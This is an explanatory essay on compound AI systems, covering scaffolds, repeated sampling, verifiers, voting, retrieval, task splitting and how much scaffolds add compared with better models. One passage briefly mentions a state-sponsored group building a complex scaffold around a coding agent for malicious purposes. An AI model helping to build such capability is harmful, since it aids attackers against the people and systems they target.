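# Compound AI systems and the pace and shape of AI's impact

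## What compound AI systems are and what the comparison asks

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts, at least one of which is a trained AI model. The other parts can be search engines, databases, test programs, ordinary code that passes text from one place to another, or further calls to the same model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. People who say that "the AI" has got better usually mean the system, and the improvement may have come from any of its parts.

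This makes it harder to judge how fast AI will change things. If nearly all improvement comes from better models, progress depends on the training runs of a few very rich companies. If a good share comes from the other parts of the system, improvements can appear between model releases, come from people who have never trained a model, and cost quite different amounts.

### The vocabulary

A model is a body of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. Give a language model the words "The capital of France is" and it computes which word probably comes next. A base model is a trained model taken by itself, before anyone adds software, tools or further models around it. (Some engineers, Bengio and colleagues among them, use the phrase more narrowly, for what comes out of the first stage of training.)

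Training compute is the computation used to make a model, which for the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, for instance when someone asks it to plan a trip. Developers can trade one for the other to some extent. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) cites OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who suggested that raising the inference cost of a question from $0.01 to $0.15 could bring the same gain on that question as raising the training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion. The paper notes that heavy use reduces the saving. At 14 extra cents a question, the added inference cost would reach $9 billion after roughly 64 billion questions.

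Retrieval means fetching outside documents or data and adding them to the model's input, as when a shop's chatbot looks up the current refund policy before it answers. A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and sequence of calls. A simple example is a program that saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompt for the next.

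An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and chooses the next action. An agent booking a flight might search for seats on Friday, find none and try Saturday without being told to. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that divide, discuss or check work. For example, one agent might draft a market report and another might check its figures.

### One bug, two routes

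Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes, and a programmer asks an AI to find and fix the bug.

With a single model call, the programmer pastes in the function that adds up the basket, along with a customer's complaint, and the model produces one answer. The answer may well be right, but the model has only the pasted text to work from and has run nothing. If the fault is in another file, the model will probably still produce a plausible patch to the wrong function. The programmer copies it into the code, runs the tests, finds that the total is still wrong, and perhaps pastes the error message back in for another try. Throughout, the programmer chooses what goes into the model, makes the change and judges the result.

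In a compound system, software takes over most of that. The request first reaches an orchestrator, the program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The orchestrator puts the programmer's sentence into a prompt template, a prepared text with standing instructions. It may also apply a routing policy that sends easy jobs to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says that builders of such systems now depend on templates and routing policies, among other things, as much as on the model.

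In the next step, retrieval, a search tool finds every file in the shop's codebase that mentions discounts and adds those files to the model's input. The model first outputs a request to run the existing tests. Because a language model can only produce text, the scaffold reads the request, runs the command and puts the result into the model's next input. The result includes an error in a rounding function, in a file that the programmer never thought to open. The model, now working as an agent, then outputs a patch to that function.

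The system can draw five different patches from the model instead of one and run the tests on each. The tests then serve as a verifier, which is any test, program, model or person that judges whether a proposed answer is right. If four patches fail, a second agent checks the one that passes for side effects, which makes this a small multi-agent system. The orchestrator then gives the programmer that patch and its test results.

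*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts such parts into models, algorithms and tools. In the shop's case, the model writes the patches, the rule that discards failing patches is an algorithm, and the test runner is a tool. Control logic determines which part runs next and what it receives. The longer route required no new model, so training compute is unchanged, but inference compute is many times higher because every turn of the loop and every extra patch requires another model call.

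### The Berkeley post

The term "compound AI system" spread from a February 2024 post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. The post, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), defined a compound system as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, such as repeated model calls, retrievers or external tools. Some of its eleven authors worked at Databricks, which sells software for building such systems, so they had a stake in the trend they described. Their colleagues at Databricks had found that 60% of customers' applications built on language models used some form of retrieval and 30% chained several steps together. The term has since become established in research. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), for example, surveys the field under the headings of retrieval, agents, models that handle images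 and sound, and orchestration.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons why developers build systems instead of waiting for a better model. One is that for some tasks, spending on system design improves results more than spending on training, and a team can often revise a design much faster than it can finish a training run. Another is that a model's knowledge is limited to its training data. A system can look up today's news, and it can also restrict an answer to the files a user has permission to see, which a model trained on all the data together cannot easily do.

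Their third reason is control. Training influences a model's behaviour but does not guarantee it, whereas a developer can filter the outputs, attach citations or check facts automatically. The last reason is that a model has a fixed quality and cost, while applications need other combinations. Code completion has to be cheap and instant, so GitHub Copilot combined smaller, carefully tuned models with search techniques. A person who needs a correct legal opinion would happily pay a few dollars for it, but a single call to GPT-4 cost a few cents, and the person could not pay more for a better answer.

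Only the first of these reasons bears much on how capable AI becomes, and the post's best-known figures illustrate it. In the post's example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but a system that samples many answers from today's model and tests each one might reach 80%. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The post cites AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's contest-programming system, in support, but for its successor, AlphaCode 2, it reports a rank among human contestants (the 85th percentile) rather than a share of problems solved. AlphaCode 2 reached that rank by generating up to a million candidate programs per problem. A machine can also test answers easily in programming, and the example would be much weaker for the legal opinion, where it can't.

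The other three reasons hold even if the 80% figure is far too high. For example, a hospital that wants answers based on that morning's records, and wants only the right doctor to see them, needs a system around the model no matter how good the model gets.

### The rival picture

The picture that the Berkeley authors were arguing against has strong evidence of its own. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text. The measure is called loss, and lower is better. Loss fell smoothly as model size, data and training compute grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the design, such as how deep or wide the network was, hardly mattered. For training compute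 C, used as efficiently as possible, they fitted

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. The small exponent does a lot of work here. Tripling the compute multiplies the loss by 3^−0.05, or about 0.95, a drop of some 5%. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take around a million times the compute. So the gains are expensive, but a company can see them coming, which is a large part of why anyone would commit a billion dollars to a training run.

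Loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, though. That paper has no formula for converting 5% less loss into a number of bugs fixed, and the step from 30% to 35% in the Berkeley post is a guess at such a conversion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall. It also treats the curve's formula as a local fit rather than a law of nature, because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

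Models have not improved through scaling alone, either. Schiestle and Imbrie note that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took new training methods as well as more compute, including learning from human ratings of the model's answers. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, though larger initial training runs were still producing gains.

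### Where the model ends

Few products are plainly a single model or plainly a compound system. When GPT-4 came out, observers argued over whether it was one model or eight, because it was rumoured to use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some sections of a network process any given input. Schiestle and Imbrie classify such cases by how the parts were trained. If a single training process shaped all the parts together, including the gate that picks the experts, the result is one model. If developers trained the experts separately and put a separate selector in front, it is a compound system.

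That test is clear but broad. Even a model combined with a program that rewords the user's question counts as a compound system, and so does almost every AI product on sale. A technique's classification can also change. Step-by-step reasoning began as an instruction in the prompt, which made it part of a system, and became part of the model when OpenAI trained o1 to do it.

Control logic has been moving in the same direction. In 2024 Zaharia and colleagues still asked whether it should be written in ordinary code or left to a model. In 2026, products sold as a single model call tools without being told to, and some start subagents that each handle part of the job. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* describes OpenAI's newest flagship as a model that manipulates real software and completes workflows. A few years ago that would have described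 a model plus a good deal of engineering. Much of that engineering is still there, including the software that executes the model's commands, but the customer no longer sees it.

Asking whether a product is a model or a system is therefore not very useful. We can compare the contributions of the model and the added parts by keeping one fixed, testing either the same model with and without the parts or the same parts with an older and a newer model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gain" for an improvement that does not come from a better base model. The size of these gains has to be measured, and it varies a good deal with the task.

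### Pace and shape

The effect on society divides into two questions, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

Pace covers when a capability arrives, how fast it improves and how fast people adopt it. A better scaffold can make a capability arrive sooner because it works with an existing model. It is less clear whether it also speeds up later improvement. If the next model does the same job unaided, the scaffold made the capability available some months earlier but didn't change the long-run trend. Goemans and colleagues expect a stronger effect from elaborate systems. They think simple additions matter less as models improve, but complex arrangements of agents and tools can gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. If so, progress in models and progress in systems would multiply each other. Their position paper, written mostly at Google DeepMind, supports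 this claim more with argument than with measurement.

Compound systems could bring capabilities sooner and still spread more slowly than plain chatbots did. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Chatbots spread quickly because they need no setup, whereas the bug-fixing system needs access to the shop's code, reliable tests and someone to connect it all. Schiestle and Imbrie compare the situation to electricity, which factories were slow to take advantage of because they first had to rearrange the shop floor.

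The shape of AI's impact means which tasks change first and which people and organisations gain. The discount-code example suggests that tasks with a cheap and reliable verifier have an advantage. Few can pay for a frontier training run, but Goemans and colleagues observe that a scaffold often costs little by comparison and that the method for building it spreads freely once known. They concede that most systems built on top of leading models do not advance the frontier at all, but some do, including some built by malicious actors. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025.

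The last part of shape is where harm arises and where people can check for it. Much current regulation focuses on the model. For example, the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act are based on total training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that at the frontier, training compute no longer determines what a system can do, though it remains useful as a first screen. Both routes in the discount-code example use the same model, so a rule based only on training compute would treat them as identical.

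## How combining calls, tools and checks raises performance

In the discount-code example, the longer route did better partly because it tried several patches and tested them, and partly because it found the right file and ran the code. Other systems pick the most common of several answers, or split a long job into short steps. These mechanisms fail in different ways, so it helps to look at them separately.

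### Many tries and a test

Repeated sampling starts with one problem and asks the model for many separate answers. A verifier then picks one that passes. Suppose the model solves the problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.3 of answering correctly on each of ten independent tries, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A perfect verifier finds a correct answer whenever there is one, so the whole system fails about 3% of the time, compared with 70% for a single try.

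Real gains are smaller, because p differs from problem to problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), up to 250 tries at each item in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with tests attached. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one try. But if each try had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, twenty tries would have fixed 97% of them. Evidently the model could fix some faults fairly often and others almost never. At the extreme, the small Pythia models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 tries at each.

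Picking out a right answer from many tries can be harder than producing one. On a set of maths word problems, a small Llama 3 model from Meta produced at least one right answer in 100 tries for 82.9% of problems, and in 10,000 tries for 98.4%. No program could test these answers, so Brown and colleagues chose a final answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 tries raised the share of correct final answers from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

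Most of the components of AlphaCode 2, the contest-programming system that the Berkeley post cited, serve this search. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), several versions of the company's Gemini Pro model, trained further on contest problems, write up to a million programs for each problem. The system runs every program on the example inputs in the problem statement and discards those that give the wrong output, which removes about 95%. About 50,000 programs remain, but the system may submit only ten. Another model therefore generates new test inputs, the system groups the programs that behave alike on them, and a scoring model picks the most promising program from each of the ten largest groups.

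On 77 problems from recent contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. This is well short of the 80% in the Berkeley post's illustration, and Google DeepMind conceded that the system needed a lot of trial and error and cost too much to run at scale. The solve rate grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs generated, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying that number by the same factor. AlphaCode 2 was still far more efficient than the original, needing only about 100 programs per problem to match the solve rate the original reached with a million.

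### When the test is wrong

The 97% figure assumes a perfect verifier, and tests are rarely perfect. Suppose p is still 0.3, but the test accepts 90% of right answers and also 10% of wrong ones. On any one try, the model gives a right answer that passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and a wrong answer that passes with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The system returns the first answer that passes, so the chance that this answer is right is

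0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

More tries raise the chance that some answer passes, but they cannot change this ratio. The system returns a right answer about 78% of the time with ten tries, and would still do so only about 79% of the time with a million. Improving the test helps much more. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 97%. The ceiling also depends on the model, and with the original test it would be 32% if p were 0.05.

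Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in practice. They drew at least 200 programs per task from models of different strengths, kept those that passed a coding benchmark's standard tests, and ran them on a much larger hidden set of tests. Among the programs they kept, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, even with unlimited tries. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted fractions to whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

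A bug that reaches users also does damage. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. Their models are now old and their tasks were simple, but the ratio above applies to any model. The study also casts some doubt on the 56% from SWE-bench Lite, because the same tests were used to choose the patches and to score them, so any wrong patch that passed was counted as correct.

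Such patches occur in real projects. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), which included a manual inspection of 212 changes to open-source software, found patches that passed the project's tests but fixed a fault in only some of the places where it occurred. Having a model write more tests does not reliably help. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests concentrate on the kinds of mistakes models make and miss many that human programmers make.

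Formal proof is the exception to this kind of ceiling. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language line by line and accepts it only if every line is valid, so it never accepts a wrong proof.

### Voting

When a system has no test for checking answers, it can ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer. This works only for questions with few possible answers, because two essays almost never match. Google used a version of this method when it launched Gemini in 2023. Zaharia and colleagues report that the system drew 32 step-by-step answers to each question in a broad multiple-choice exam and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. It scored 90.0%, against 83.7% for the same model with a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt also left out the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated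 sampling.

Voting over repeated calls favors the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from fact-checking. On one claim, a single call to GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so with hundreds of calls the wrong answer wins practically every vote. On an easier claim, where a single call was right 67% of the time, more calls made the right answer nearly certain.

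Most sets of questions contain both easy and hard ones, so accuracy can rise and then fall as calls are added. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a single call is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions but only 40% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 67% with one call per question, 70% with three and 71% with five. With five calls, nearly all the easy questions are answered correctly, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so further calls lower overall accuracy toward 60%. The formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the best number of calls also gives about five here, and they saw the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on real questions. Many of those questions would be easy for a newer model, but other questions would still be hard for it.

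An obvious remedy is to poll different models in the hope that they make different mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. When two models on a Stanford leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

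Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This reduces the benefit of combining the best available models in a panel. Similar errors also make one model less reliable at checking another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

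Flawed exams may explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flawed questions. But voting also fell short in a newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

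### Retrieval and tools

Sampling and voting can only draw on what the model can already produce. They can't supply facts that weren't in its training data, so a system needs retrieval to answer questions about recent news or private files.

The effect of search on other questions is harder to isolate. Zaharia and colleagues describe Medprompt, a Microsoft system for medical exams that searches a database for solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to GPT-4's input. It beat GPT-4's earlier accuracy by 9%, but it also generated and compared up to 11 answers per question, so the search cannot account for the whole gain.

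Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right document or because the model misreads it. If each step works nine times in ten, the system gives a well-founded answer about 81% of the time. Fetching more documents makes a miss less likely but lengthens the input. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which longer inputs made models less reliable even when retrieval was perfect. An outdated document can be worse than none. For example, a shop's chatbot that finds last year's refund policy will probably quote it as if it were current.

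Other tools perform computations. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems by pairing a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the loop, the engine first derives every fact it can from the problem. It often gets stuck, because many olympiad proofs need a point that is not in the original figure, and the engine cannot add one. The language model then proposes a point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine derives whatever follows from it. This repeats until the engine reaches the statement to be proved. A useless suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

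According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind's AI system solves geometry problems like a math Olympian*, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad within the standard time limit, while the best earlier system solved 10. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), which puts AlphaGeometry's score at 24, reports that adding points at random, with no neural network, also solved 25. That project's engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, which probably helped. Placing points by simple geometric rules did better still. The engine and the search therefore seem to account for much of AlphaGeometry's success, and the language model's suggestions for less than the original result implied.

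The method is hard to apply in other fields because the engine only accepts problems in a formal language. Trinh and colleagues note that in most areas of mathematics, translating human proofs into a form a machine can check takes too much work. Fields outside mathematics often have no set of rules to translate into.

### Splitting a task into steps

If a task has n steps, all of them have to be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

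p^n

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model with an excellent exam score of 99% would therefore still fail most jobs of that length.

Splitting the job lets the system correct an error before the next step builds on it, although splitting alone does not change this product. Suppose three agents do every step and the system takes the majority answer. Even if agents that err always give the same wrong answer, a step fails only when at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 37% to about 97%.

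This assumes that the agents err independently. If half of each agent's errors are shared, all three go wrong together on 0.5% of steps, and voting cannot correct those errors. A step then fails about 0.51% of the time, and 100 steps succeed about 60% of the time. Adding agents barely helps, because even a thousand voters per step could not raise the success rate above 0.995^100, or 61%. It is hard to say how large the shared part is in practice, because that depends on how often models fail together. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed.

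Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant, took splitting tasks about as far as it can go. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models working alone had solved the puzzle with five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

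MAKER handled each move separately. Each call went to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the new position to the next call. It discarded any answer that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because both suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

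The arithmetic explains why so few votes were enough. If a call is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, waiting for a lead of k votes gets the step right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and a lead of three, a step fails about once in a million, so the full puzzle would succeed about 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini erred on the order of once in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough for MAKER.

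The errors were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected by chance. Discarding those answers removed some of these double errors.

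The Towers of Hanoi is close to the most favourable case possible. Every prompt included a known procedure for solving it, so the model only had to follow instructions. The steps are all alike, and under a fixed strategy each has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that they wanted to test execution separately from insight, the ability to come up with the plan. They also started with a task already divided into steps. In a preliminary extension, they had agents vote on how to break up large multiplications and called the results promising, but multiplication also has a known procedure.

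MAKER weakens the argument that small error rates rule out very long tasks, but it provides much less evidence about jobs whose steps are unclear at the start. Checking a company's invoices against its bank statements looks somewhat like the puzzle, but nobody can list in advance the steps for deciding whether to buy the company, or say what a right answer to each would be.

### Which tasks benefit

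The gains should therefore come first in tasks that people can easily check, split into small steps or settle by looking something up. Fixing the discount bug meets all three conditions, which helps explain why so much of this research is about programming. For a legal opinion, a system can look up the statutes, but the Colombian results suggest that a panel of models would not make up for the lack of a test. A business strategy is even harder to check, because the test may take years and happen only once.

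The model also has to get the answer right at least some of the time, and small differences in how often it does can greatly affect the result of a vote. For example, on the claim that GPT-3.5 got right 34% of the time, it gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. If a slightly better model were right 50% of the time and gave that wrong answer 40% of the time, a single call would improve by 16 percentage points, but a large vote would go from almost always wrong to almost always right.

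## How much a scaffold adds, compared with a better model

Most of the gains so far are in percentage points, which are hard to compare across tests. Gaining ten points may require a far better model on a maths exam but only a slightly better one on a reading test. To compare a scaffold with a better model, we need a common unit, and one candidate is training compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

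Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement as an added technique. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with training compute C, and measure its performance p on a test.
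2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same C, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a maths test without a calculator and 50% with one. If a model without a calculator would need five times the training compute to score 50%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

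Step three is the hard one because measuring C′ directly could take a large training run. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments. Often they could find only a bigger model that the smaller, improved one had beaten, which gives a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a model of about 6 billion parameters with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is above 20.

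In other cases they could interpolate. One study of maths verifiers found that about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points. Training the verifier on every step of the reasoning, instead of only on final answers, raised it by 8. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Setting up a technique typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute needed to run it varied much more, as these examples from Davidson and colleagues show.

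| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 |
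| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Better selection among AlphaCode's programs | about 6 on a coding test | about 0.45% | under 2 |

The costs cover computation only. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take over a thousand hours at five seconds each.

The best-known survey of these gains provides fairly thin evidence about scaffolds. Only LATS is a scaffold in the narrow sense. The survey also covers techniques that change the model itself, such as further training on cleaner data. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to calculate a gain for two other scaffolds in their summary. The LATS figure comes from a test in which GPT-3.5 in the scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and it depends on outside estimates of how much compute OpenAI used for each model.

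### Why the numbers run high

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the set as a whole is informative. One problem is that researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it looks best. Another is that some of the larger models used for comparison had too little training data for their size. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was one of these, so it was easier to beat than its compute would suggest. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, they got smaller figures.

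The measure is also unreliable on tests where extra training compute hardly helps. Matching even a modest improvement on such a test would take a huge amount of compute, if it were possible at all, so the estimated gain becomes enormous. One of their extrapolations, for a model with extra maths training and majority voting, was 1,200,000. They describe some of the estimates in that set as implausibly high.

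A gain measured at one model size may not hold at another. Step-by-step prompting, for instance, helps large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of training methods, therefore uses a function f(C), instead of a single number, to give a different multiplier at each level of compute. Nearly all the figures in the 2023 survey come from models that are now obsolete or tiny by current standards, so there is no good reason to apply them unchanged to a 2026 model.

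### From compute to months

A compute-equivalent gain becomes easier to picture as time. If developers increase training compute by a factor of r each year, a gain of g is worth

12 × ln(g) / ln(r) months

With r = 5, a gain of 5 is worth 12 months and a gain of 20 about 22 months. But developers also find training methods that get more from the same compute. If these add another factor of 3 a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a gain of 5 is worth only about 7 months and a gain of 20 about 13 months.

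These are months of progress on one test. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator improves it at arithmetic. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The most extreme case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and ratings. Its gain at following instructions was over 3,900, or about five years of progress at r = 5. But it showed little or no improvement on many standard language tests, so the gain does not mean that OpenAI was five years ahead of its rivals overall.

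We also can't add up the months from different techniques. Five techniques with a gain of 5 each would be worth five years if their gains multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspect they don't, at least when the techniques are aimed at the same task. They had too few studies of combinations to check. They still thought future techniques could add enough to justify a safety buffer when developers test models for dangerous abilities.

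The calculation often can't be done for agents, because no amount of training compute would let a model without tools match an agent that can run programs or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead, and researchers have since done this on a much larger scale.

### The leaderboard analysis

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of models running in different scaffolds. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and two colleagues at MIT FutureTech analysed its results for 18 models on tests that included programming, web browsing and scientific work. They found that in some cases one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about a factor of ten a year, so they equate the largest of these differences with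 roughly two years of progress. These are years of falling prices, so they can't be added to the months calculated above.

They also claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation in results than models do. To test this, they first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

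The result depends heavily on the comparison scaffold. For most tests, the leaderboard had one scaffold built for that test and one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this general scaffold, which seems to have been a weak baseline for some work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The 34-point gap in each case may mean that the specialist scaffold is good or, equally, that the general one hinders the model.

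Builders may also have overfitted the specialist scaffolds, tuning them to one benchmark in ways that would not help elsewhere. The statistical method probably favours scaffolds, because most specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and each gets an estimate that fits that benchmark, while a model gets a single estimate across benchmarks. Holding cost constant also understates what the models contribute, because better models tend to cost more.

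The analysis is more convincing in showing that a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a test of research questions that require browsing and reading files, switching to a specialist scaffold improved some models and made others worse. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds. On a set of scientific programming tasks, by contrast, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. Gundlach and colleagues also speculate that scaffolds will concentrate the industry, because a company can train a model and its scaffold together.

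### When both scaffolds are good

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put a lot of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, compared them with its own much plainer scaffolds. It measured each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data at random and recalculated the time horizons (a bootstrap). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it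 did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A lack of computation doesn't seem to explain the result for Claude Code, since quadrupling its token budget to 32 million barely changed the estimate. People usually use these products interactively, but METR's tasks leave the agent to work alone, which may explain some of the result. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for that scaffold, could plausibly have done better, though it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still be a large effect, so the test doesn't rule out a real advantage.

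*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found something similar with 642 software tasks, three open-weight models and three scaffolds. One scaffold gave the model only a command line, and the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the task itself 32%. The model's share would presumably have been larger if the test had included a much weaker or much stronger model. Still, one of the three models lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one scaffold. Token use varied more. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

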